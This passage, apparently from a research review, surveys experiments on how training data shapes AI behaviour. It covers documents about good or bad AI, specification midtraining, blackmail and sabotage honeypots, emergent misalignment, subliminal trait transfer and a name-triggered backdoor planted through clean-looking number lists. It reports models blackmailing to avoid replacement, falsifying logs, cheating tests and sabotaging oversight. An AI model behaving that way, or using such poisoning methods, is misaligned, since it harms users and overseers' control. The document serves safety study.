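| Training text | Article questions | Held-out questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
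| Ordinary corpus | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Filtered corpus | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Negative documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Negative documents in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 42 |
| Negative documents after midtraining | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Positive documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Positive documents in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Positive documents after midtraining | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Positive documents worked far better than filtering, and they worked equally well on the held-out questions. Combining them with filtering brought little further gain after post-training. Filtering leaves almost no training text about AI systems in high-stakes situations, whereas the positive documents often describe an AI considering the misaligned action and rejecting it.

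The benefit persisted through post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and about 260,000 preference pairs, and through another 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning on Python code and multiple-choice questions. Maini and colleagues' ordinary model, by contrast, lost most of the gains it had made from post-training. But the two teams measured different things, and choosing the better of two described actions may well be more durable than refusing a harmful request.

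Before post-training, documents added late in training had the largest effect. In the final-stage versions, the team trained the finished base model on another billion tokens, 500 million of them synthetic. The synthetic tokens made up less than 0.1% of the model's total training text, yet negative synthetic documents raised misaligned choices from 45% to 74%. A datasheet listing only each source's overall share would make such an addition look negligible. To judge its likely effect, an outsider would also need to know when the model trained on it.

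Surprisingly, the model given negative documents throughout training made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the baseline, 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as with the 4chan text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model's misaligned choices had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while the share of negative documents stayed the same. The team has no explanation for that drop.

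### How far to trust the multiple-choice results

Each question has two options, so a model that guesses will score 50%. The baseline's score of 45% is therefore weak evidence that ordinary web text gives a model bad tendencies. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, and the baseline model was the most likely to choose by position rather than content. This position bias pulls scores towards 50%, so it may explain part of the gap between the ordinary and filtered corpora. It can't explain the scores of 9% with positive documents and 74% with late negative documents, which are too far from 50%.

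A more immediate concern is that the documents resemble the test. The team wrote documents about the very scenarios in the article questions, and even the held-out questions cover related dangers in the same two-option format. The team also tried positive fiction, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion. The fiction did much worse than the targeted documents. This may be because novels are largely plot and scenery and contain too little about how an AI should act, or equally because the targeted documents teach the answers to a particular type of question. Broad personality scores, such as openness and agreeableness, hardly changed.

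The positive documents lowered average scores on seven general benchmarks from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The documents' message may not be the cause, because the score also fell to 46% for the model given negative documents throughout. Each condition had only one training run, so the team couldn't measure how much scores vary by chance.

The positive documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly in general. All four main models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and none of the four corpora gave consistent protection.

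### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. Korbak and his co-workers made three versions of a pretrained model. They trained one on 230,000 of the positive documents (about 340 million tokens), another on as many negative documents, and a third on neither. They then put all three through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask or amplify the documents' effect.

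On Tice and colleagues' questions, the version trained with positive documents did best of the three and the version trained with negative documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the held-out questions. All three versions chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9-billion-weight models had.

The chat tests gave less clear results. They included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in contexts taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone who threatens to replace it. The version with positive documents and the version with negative documents scored about the same on five of the seven tests. The positive version did better on blackmail, and the negative version did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both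 did at least as well as the version with no added documents.

In the agent tests, the model could break rules covertly or cheat on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The positive version scored best on two tests, which concerned colluding with another agent and falsifying logs, and worst on one about checking long documents. Averaged over all the agent tests, the three versions did not differ significantly.

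OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind make alignment more prominent to the model, which might help it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. The chat results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not include a model trained on the same amount of synthetic text about another subject. So it is hard to tell whether the subject of the documents mattered or whether any extra training of this kind would have helped.

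The original team replied that differences on questions close to the documents had survived heavy reinforcement learning, with no loss of capability, and that there were gains on some of the agent tests their documents had targeted most clearly. They accepted that descriptions of behaviour are harder to turn into good conduct in agent tasks, and agreed that the documents probably work mainly by making alignment more prominent. They added that better documents might do more, since they had built the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question.

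That is a fair defence of further research, but it means giving up much of the original interpretation. If documents about treacherous AI help about as much as documents about trustworthy AI, the model is not simply copying the characters in them. Geodesic Research, the organisation behind the original study, has since written that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution". It now works on midtraining instead of full pretraining, and is testing whether the effects persist after reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

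### What could explain the different results

The two experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights | About the size of o4-mini |
| Added text about AI | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 0.5 billion late | 0.34 billion tokens, late |
| Ordinary text mixed in | Yes | No |
| Later training | Demonstrations and preference pairs, some about safety | Demonstrations and reinforcement learning on reasoning, none about safety |
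| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, chat tests and agent tests |

The type of test explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. OpenAI's three model versions differed on the two-option questions but not, on average, in the agent tests. The same models took both kinds of test, so their size and training cannot explain that contrast. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for realistic agent tests. The two studies therefore agree on the type of test they both used, and the disappointing results come from tests that only OpenAI ran.

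Post-training probably explains why OpenAI's gaps were smaller. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this, using an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. Some models trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about clerks who pick the cheapest crew. Fine-tuning then used 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%, even though the model had trained on 190 million tokens about the charter. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so chat tests would have missed the change.

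Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Charter documents raised charter-following in one model by 34 points over a control after ordinary fine-tuning, but by 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the team let models reason in writing, some quoted phrases from the charter but still chose the cheapest crew. Most conditions had a single training run and the setting is artificial, but the results show how a model can retain the documents' content and still stop acting on it.

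Model size is a less likely explanation. Baines and colleagues found clear effects in models of 12 to 110 billion weights, but no effect in their 4-billion-weight model. The amount of text is harder to rule out. Tice and colleagues got large effects from 500 million tokens late in training, not many more than OpenAI used, but as OpenAI notes, a model with more pretraining may need more. OpenAI also suggests trying other kinds of document, such as text about a model's specification. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such text does reduce misbehaviour in agent tests.

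### Do stories about bad AI make AI bad?

There is good evidence that documents added to training can change a model's behaviour under some conditions. Concentrating negative documents at the end of training made a small model choose the misaligned action far more often, including in scenarios the documents did not cover. Post-training removed only part of the effect.

It is weaker evidence about the stories already on the web, which are scattered through the corpus much like the negative documents that Tice and colleagues spread throughout training. The model trained that way was only slightly worse than the baseline on article questions, no worse on held-out ones, and better than the baseline after post-training. Filtering out writing about AI helped, but it also removed neutral text, and part of the gain may be an artefact of how the baseline model picked its answers. In OpenAI's chat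 tests, the model trained on negative documents did at least as well as the one trained on none.

The way a story presents bad behaviour also seems to matter. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens about AI systems that misbehave. The documents described this behaviour as part of a special research mode, named by a newly invented token, and described the systems as well behaved otherwise. The team then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with a system prompt saying that it was in this mode. Outside the mode, its average misalignment score on six tests unrelated to the advice was 0.17, compared with 0.41 for a model that had the same fine-tuning and prompt but had not been trained on the documents. The prompt alone did not reduce misalignment.

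Training on a lot of text about bad AI can reduce misbehaviour if the text gives the model a reason to treat that behaviour as an exception. The method is not yet dependable, because the results did not replicate consistently in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts that resembled the research mode brought back some of the bad behaviour. Adding a plain instruction to give harmful advice during fine-tuning, with no special documents beforehand, worked at least as well.

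A capable system might seek resources and freedom from interference even if it had never read stories about AIs that did, because both are useful for almost any goal. None of these experiments tests that possibility, because none trains a highly capable agent on a corpus without such stories. Geodesic Research itself now considers long reinforcement learning a likely cause of misbehaviour in the most advanced models, because this training can reward habits such as appearing to succeed or taking unauthorised steps to finish a task.

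On present evidence, developers have more reason to add good examples than to delete stories about bad AI. Kyle O'Brien, a co-author of the original study, largely agrees. He thinks self-fulfilling misalignment is real but is unsure that it is the most pressing risk, and he notes that the study contains no request for people to stop writing about dangerous AI.

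## Experiments that teach a model a written specification

A specification is a written description of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. A developer can train a model on text about a specification, much as Tice and colleagues trained models on stories about well-behaved AI systems. Developers hope that a model that has learned the reasons for a rule will apply it in situations the training didn't demonstrate.

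In experiments so far, teaching a model a written specification has worked well when later training agrees with the specification and demonstrates most of its rules. It can fail when as little as 2% of the later examples contradict the specification.

### Why demonstrations leave the motive open

The same demonstrations can fit several motives. Li, Wichers and colleagues, who introduced model spec midtraining, fine-tuned models on the same conversations, in which the assistant prefers cream cheese. The conversations don't show whether it prefers cream cheese because it is affordable or because it is American. Before the fine-tuning, one model was trained on documents that explained the preference by affordability, and another on documents that explained it by support for America. After the fine-tuning, the first model favoured affordability and the second favoured America.

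A formula for updating beliefs helps to explain this. Let A and B be two possible motives and D the demonstrations. The odds of A against B after seeing D are

p(A | D) / p(B | D) = [p(A) / p(B)] × [p(D | A) / p(D | B)]

If both motives predict the demonstrations equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they started. Training on a specification is meant to change those starting odds. Suppose it makes A a million times as likely as B. If fine-tuning then includes examples that are each ten times as likely under B as under A, six of them bring the odds back to even. The numbers are invented, and training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but real models can be similarly sensitive to a few examples.

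Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six open models. They pointed out that documents praising America might make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever the fine-tuning. To show that the documents change what a model learns from the cheese conversations, their effect must be larger when those conversations follow:

[T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)] > 0

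T is the model's score for the value in question. The table gives the left-hand side for each model. A dagger marks results statistically distinguishable from zero, though Gemma's result for America only just qualifies.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160† |
| Gemma | +0.115† | +0.043† |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092† |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199† | +0.010 |
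| Granite | +0.084† | +0.062† |

The effect exists but is small and inconsistent. Llama had the largest effect for America and none for affordability, and Mistral Nemo had the reverse. Some of the original data and scoring code was unavailable, so differences in set-up may explain part of the variation.

### Results for agents

Li, Wichers and colleagues also tested models as agents inside fictional companies, where a model could do something harmful, such as blackmail, to reach its goal or avoid being replaced. The fine-tuning data contained about 10,000 demonstrations with written reasoning. Baines and colleagues re-measured the published models. The table shows how often each model misbehaved, as a percentage.

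| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, re-measured | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant training | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Demonstrations | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Specification documents, then demonstrations | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The falls from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3 combine the effects of documents and demonstrations. For Qwen2.5, the documents account for most of the improvement. For Qwen3, demonstrations alone produced 40 points of the 47-point fall, and in the re-measurement the documents added only about three more.

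According to Baines and colleagues, the original team found that fine-tuning generalised better when the documents linked each behaviour to the value behind it. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) followed up this work on Google's Gemini 3 Flash in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. They agree that teaching reasons can help. They also found that fine-tuning on chats instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data, so documents are not the only way to teach a motive.

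### Better reasoning in the demonstrations

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion while trying to stop its models from blackmailing people in tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three "honeypots", scenarios that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

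The team first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved correctly, but this lowered the rate only to 15%.

The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, which they deleted before training. In the best version of the instruction, the model was told to think carefully about its role, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to humans even when it thinks a rule is unjust. With the instruction, the assistant made the same choices as before but gave fuller reasons. In one transcript without it, an AI system that assesses ship damage wrote at length about its goals and dismissed sabotaging a rival in two sentences. In a transcript with the instruction, the assistant explained that changing performance data would be falsification and planned to raise the unfair comparison through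 proper channels.

Training on the better-reasoned responses cut the misalignment rate to about 3%, and enlarging the set to about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. The results were similar when the team limited each dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference in quality.

These transcripts still closely resembled the test. Training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere, and it makes the test less useful for detecting problems. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

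The team therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, suggests different levels of approval for different risks, and says operations staff and executives should be involved. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the honeypots as training on the 85-million-token set. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment.

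### How Anthropic made the advice dataset

The pipeline had six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it, for example by removing details that a real user would not include.
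5. Generate a response, using a system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit it better.

Kutasov and colleagues then left out individual steps. Without step 4, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's roughly 1%. Without step 6, it was 19%, close to the original model's 22%. So conversations about ethical dilemmas did little without the final rewrite.

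This makes the dataset hard to judge from a summary. A datasheet could accurately describe both versions as conversations where Claude advises on ethical dilemmas, yet one version left the model at 19% and the other at about 1%. An outsider would need to read the responses or see a record of how Anthropic produced them, including any instructions it deleted before training.

### Turning a constitution into documents

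Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, to change how the models expected AI characters to behave. They had noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and concluded that the model was partly falling back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining.

To get enough variety, the team had Claude list about a hundred types of document and divide them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for being sceptical about AI progress. Claude then wrote documents of each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude revised them. Documents could criticise the constitution, but any behaviour they attributed to Claude had to comply with it.

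The model learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat containing unfamiliar claims may teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

The best mixture combined constitution documents with fiction about well-behaved AI and reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Blackmail continued to fall as the team increased the corpus to 350 million tokens. The fiction included about 12,000 stories about characters with good "mental health" who set boundaries and handle self-criticism well. Adding these stories reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although the stories did not depict such situations.

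Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction, but they mostly gave the heroes of existing novels a kind AI companion. Anthropic's stories narrate how the character thinks and why it acts, which may explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues are not sure this psychological content matters, and say any stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

The trained models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, which suggests that they learned some of the constitution as facts about a character and did not fully adopt it as their own. The difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

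### How a few contrary examples can undo the training

Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment is the hardest test of the method so far. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% when 2% of the fine-tuning examples were changed to favour the cheapest crew. In a control model never trained on the charter documents, it fell from 37% to 5%. Training on the documents therefore raised charter-following by 53 percentage points before the change and by 8 points after it.

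Training on more documents hardly helped. With a billion training tokens instead of 190 million, the model still followed the charter only 17% of the time after the same change. It also chose the charter's crew less often as that crew became more expensive. Without the contrary examples, price made little difference.

The team's chat tests missed the drop in how well the model followed the charter. The tests included a quiz on the charter, questions about how the model would pick a crew, and everyday conflicts between rules and profit. In one conflict, a supplier should get the next order under a fairness policy, but another is cheaper.

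Including the charter's full text in the context raised a 27-billion-parameter model's compliance, but reminding the model to follow the charter, which was mentioned only by name, made no significant difference. A deployer may therefore need to include a rule in the system prompt even when the developer has trained the model on it.

The specification documents gave more protection in Baines and colleagues' version of the agent experiment. The researchers replaced some of the roughly 10,000 good demonstrations with ones that violated the specification. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 misbehaved after training on both the documents and the demonstrations.

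| Demonstrations that violated the specification | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 2% | 31% |
| 20% | 67% |

Without the documents, the rate was 65% when 2% of the demonstrations were bad, so the documents roughly halved the damage. When 20% were bad, the model returned to its original rate. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its original rate only when 80% were bad.

The original paper had suggested greater resistance to bad data, but its chart for that test started at about 50% misalignment for a Qwen2.5 model that the paper elsewhere reported at 5%. The higher starting point left little room for the result to get worse. Baines and colleagues found the discrepancy because the original team had published its trained models, which outsiders could test.

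The other 98% of the fine-tuning data probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. In the shipping test, those examples fitted both motives, so they did not support the charter. In the agent test, they showed the model following the specification, which worked against the bad examples. This fits the earlier formula, in which examples that suit both motives leave the odds unchanged.

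### Rules that no demonstration covers

A specification is attractive mainly because it can cover situations missing from the demonstrations. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on decisions that clearly followed the charter but involved only five of its seven rules. The other two appeared only in the documents. One of these rules barred any crew that had already completed three runs that week.

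Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, even without the documents. For the two rules that were not demonstrated, training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in a 110-billion-weight model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-weight model. Even with this improvement, the larger model followed these two rules only about half the time, which is not dependable enough for a safeguard.

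Even this improvement depended partly on demonstrations. About half of the documents contained worked examples of clerks applying the rules. For a 12-billion-weight model, the team replaced all of these examples with descriptions. After fine-tuning on choices that fitted both motives, this model followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% with worked examples and 22% with no charter documents.

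In a second test, the team invented a programming language called Python 4, with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. Four rules appeared in both the documents and the fine-tuning examples, and four appeared only in the documents. In the largest model, 1,024 fine-tuning examples raised use of the demonstrated rules from 76% to 91% but lowered use of the other four from 75% to 50%. The model still solved more coding problems than before, because it found solutions that didn't need those four rules. A developer who looked only at completed tasks would have concluded that the model had learned the whole language.

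Cho, Tice and colleagues tested a similar method in *Constitutional midtraining* (2026). According to Baines and colleagues' summary, training on constitution documents helped in several settings, but helped less when models had to resist active pressure or a conflict after fine-tuning.

### What happens after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning weakened the effects of documents in both OpenAI's experiment and the shipping experiment. When the shipping model could reason in writing, the documents had a moderate benefit, which shrank slightly over 256 training steps.

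Anthropic got a more favourable result. Kutasov and colleagues trained three versions of a small Claude model on constitution documents and left a fourth without that training. They then gave all four reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and the first three kept their advantage over the fourth.

These findings are compatible because the teams rewarded different things. Anthropic's rewards supported the constitution, while OpenAI's were for reasoning tasks, and the shipping test gave the same reward whether the model followed the charter or chose the cheapest crew. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will keep following a specification after reinforcement learning that does not support it. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

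Rewards can also teach good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. Anthropic found that its harmlessness training generalised somewhat better when some of the training conversations included tools and more varied system prompts, even though the tools were useless for the task.

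### How firmly models hold what documents teach them

A model might repeat what it has read without relying on it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with 24 false facts, such as the claim that cakes usually bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each fact, they trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated it as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this training with a persuasive system prompt and with a method that edits the relevant weights directly.

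They measured "belief depth" by testing whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, and whether it kept to the fact when challenged. They also checked whether the model's internal activity for the fact resembled its activity for true statements.

Both the documents and the system prompt made models use the false facts in related tasks, while direct editing mostly failed. Only the beliefs taught by documents also held up when challenged. Most survived a four-turn debate with another model and a warning that the model being tested had just been fine-tuned on something false. In a separate test, letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer made almost no difference.

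Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were weaker. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to check a text that stated it. Simple classifiers using the model's internal activity could also distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but failed on the most plausible ones, such as invented news events dated after the model's training data ended.

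*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to achieve the same depth of belief through the context. The researchers trained a model on documents that each followed a system prompt stating the relevant fact, so that it would learn to treat facts in the system prompt as true. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the trained model gave in to repeated objections more readily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

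This is encouraging for teaching a specification, because a statement about how a new model behaves contradicts little of what the model has already learned. But Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and caution that results may differ for values. The shipping experiment supports that caution.

### When the method is likely to work

A specification is most useful when it explains good demonstrations. The developer needs to check that later examples and rewards don't contradict it, and to test the model's actions as well as its stated values. The most important rules need their own demonstrations, because models did not learn them reliably from documents alone.

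It is unclear how often real training meets these conditions. Anthropic reports large improvements in its models, but it used private data and training methods that outsiders cannot fully reproduce. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that leading developers may have better methods than theirs. To judge which result is the better guide to a particular product, an outsider would need to know how much of the product's later training conflicts with its specification, and published specifications don't include that information.

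## Experiments in which harmless-looking data changes behaviour

To judge whether later training conflicts with a specification, someone has to inspect the data and predict what a model will learn from it, and that prediction can be badly wrong. Some models have learned to favour owls from lists of numbers, and others have called for enslaving humans after training on faulty code. Researchers created most of the data specifically for these experiments, so the results show that such effects exist but not how common they are in commercial training.

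Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts with documents that treated them as true. Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that documents describing a claim as false can also lead a model to treat it as true, an effect they call negation neglect. Suppose a developer trains the drug-dose assistant on articles debunking the idea that 8 g of paracetamol a day is safe. A reviewer would approve every article, but the training might make the assistant more likely to treat that dose as safe.

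### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, with no comment pointing them out. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, praising Nazi ideology or recommending illegal acts. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The team first reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

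Training on the same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. A reviewer who read only the assistant's answers could not have told the two datasets apart. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the intention the answers imply, which is bad when the assistant gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user.

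Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that training on harmless conversations in which the assistant expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, caused some emergent misalignment. Training on popular tastes did not.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. If the model is then fine-tuned to give bad answers, strengthening a malicious character lowers the training error, because such a character would give those answers. The model then also shows more of that character's other habits.

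The OpenAI team tested this with a sparse autoencoder, the tool Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The feature also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. It is only part of the explanation, because it led to illegal recommendations but not to factual errors. Other features, several of them related to sarcasm, could produce those errors.

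Wang and colleagues got the same effect from bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice, which is the hardest for a reviewer to spot, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. In sets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. Both shares are far larger than the 2% of contrary examples that undid training on the shipping charter.

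The more realistic tests gave weaker results. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A model trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt saying that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept 10,000 continuations that fit a strict numerical format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%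 before fine-tuning. Lists from a teacher without the owl prompt had no comparable effect. The team calls this transfer of traits subliminal learning.

Misalignment spread in the same way from a teacher model that was GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code. The team removed every list containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. A filter removed 56% of this text because the answer was wrong or the reasoning looked suspicious. Students trained on the rest gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

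The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same base model, or base models that behave very similarly. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably transmit preferences to Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did transmit preferences to each other, and an OpenAI developer has reportedly said the two share a starting point. This pattern suggests that the lists contain no coded reference to owls, since any capable model should have been able to detect one. Placing the lists in the context instead of training on them also had no effect.

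Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain the condition. For squared error, the argument is short. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and one small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number task change when its weights change. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by JΔ. A small step that makes the student imitate the teacher moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

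Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's and almost always points partly the same way, whatever the task. The argument does not hold if the two models start from different weights, because their outputs then differ for other reasons too. It also covers only a single small step, whereas fine-tuning takes many.

In practice the effect is erratic. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found it in only some open-weight models and settings, and small changes to the prompt could greatly alter its size. Results from OpenAI's fine-tuning service are more consistent, but outsiders can't see how that service trains models.

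Still, the shared-base condition is common in industry, where companies routinely train new models on the outputs of earlier versions. In the blog post *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and his co-authors report that neither manual inspection nor language-model classifiers reliably detected the traits in the data. A record of which model wrote each document would at least show where the risk lies. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, see promise in examining the weight changes that the data would cause. In their tests, these changes correlated with the internal shift that had given the teacher its trait.

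### When clean data strengthens a hidden effect

Before using a suspicious dataset, a developer might fine-tune a model on it and watch for changes. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how this check can fail.

Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. None of the 5,000 lists they kept contained a German word. A student model trained on these "poisoned" lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 clean lists, which Qwen3-8B had written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the student gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none of those that didn't. It had learned a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, in this case the name.

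Extra training doesn't explain why adding clean lists led to German answers. A student trained on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps still gave no German answers, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time. The effect also depended on the kind of clean data. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions and answers eliminated the German answers, as did removing all the names. In sets of 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all or none were.

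The table shows results from other settings, as the percentage of test cases with the trigger in which the trait appeared.

| Trait and model | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| German answers, Qwen3-8B | 0 | 72.0 |
| German answers, Gemma-3-4b | 0 | 98.7 |
| 19th-century persona, Qwen3-8B | 8.1 | 71.9 |
| Misaligned answers, Qwen3-8B | 6.7 | 15.7 |
| Digits misread as 7, small image classifier | 9.8 | 60.5 |

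The persona came from training on a mix of current bird names and names out of use since the 19th century. The training answers came from a book rather than another model, so the effect doesn't require subliminal learning. The model that judged the persona was lenient, which makes the exact rates uncertain. Training on poisoned data that showed an assistant cheating on small tasks modestly increased the rate of misaligned answers, which was already 4.3% without that training.

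### A worked example with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain their results with ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. Every poisoned list has two features that could account for the German trait: the number task and the name Michael. Let x be the part of the trait that the student links to the task and y the part it links to the name.

If the strength of the trait is set at 1, the student fits the poisoned lists when x + y is close to 1. It fits the clean lists, which have the task but neither the name nor the trait, when x is close to 0. The penalties pull both x and y towards 0. The penalty on y is larger because a name is a small part of the prompt, so the student must change more to give it the same influence.

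Take 10 poisoned lists, n clean lists, and penalties of 1 and 10. The student minimises

10(1 − x − y)² + nx² + x² + 10y²

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

10(1 − x − y) = (n + 1)x = 10y

Without clean lists, n = 0 and x = 10y. Substituting gives 10(1 − 11y) = 10y, so y = 1/12. With 99 clean lists, x = y/10, which gives 10(1 − 1.1y) = 10y and y = 1/2.1.

| Clean lists | Attributed to the task (x) | Attributed to the name (y) |
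|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 99 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

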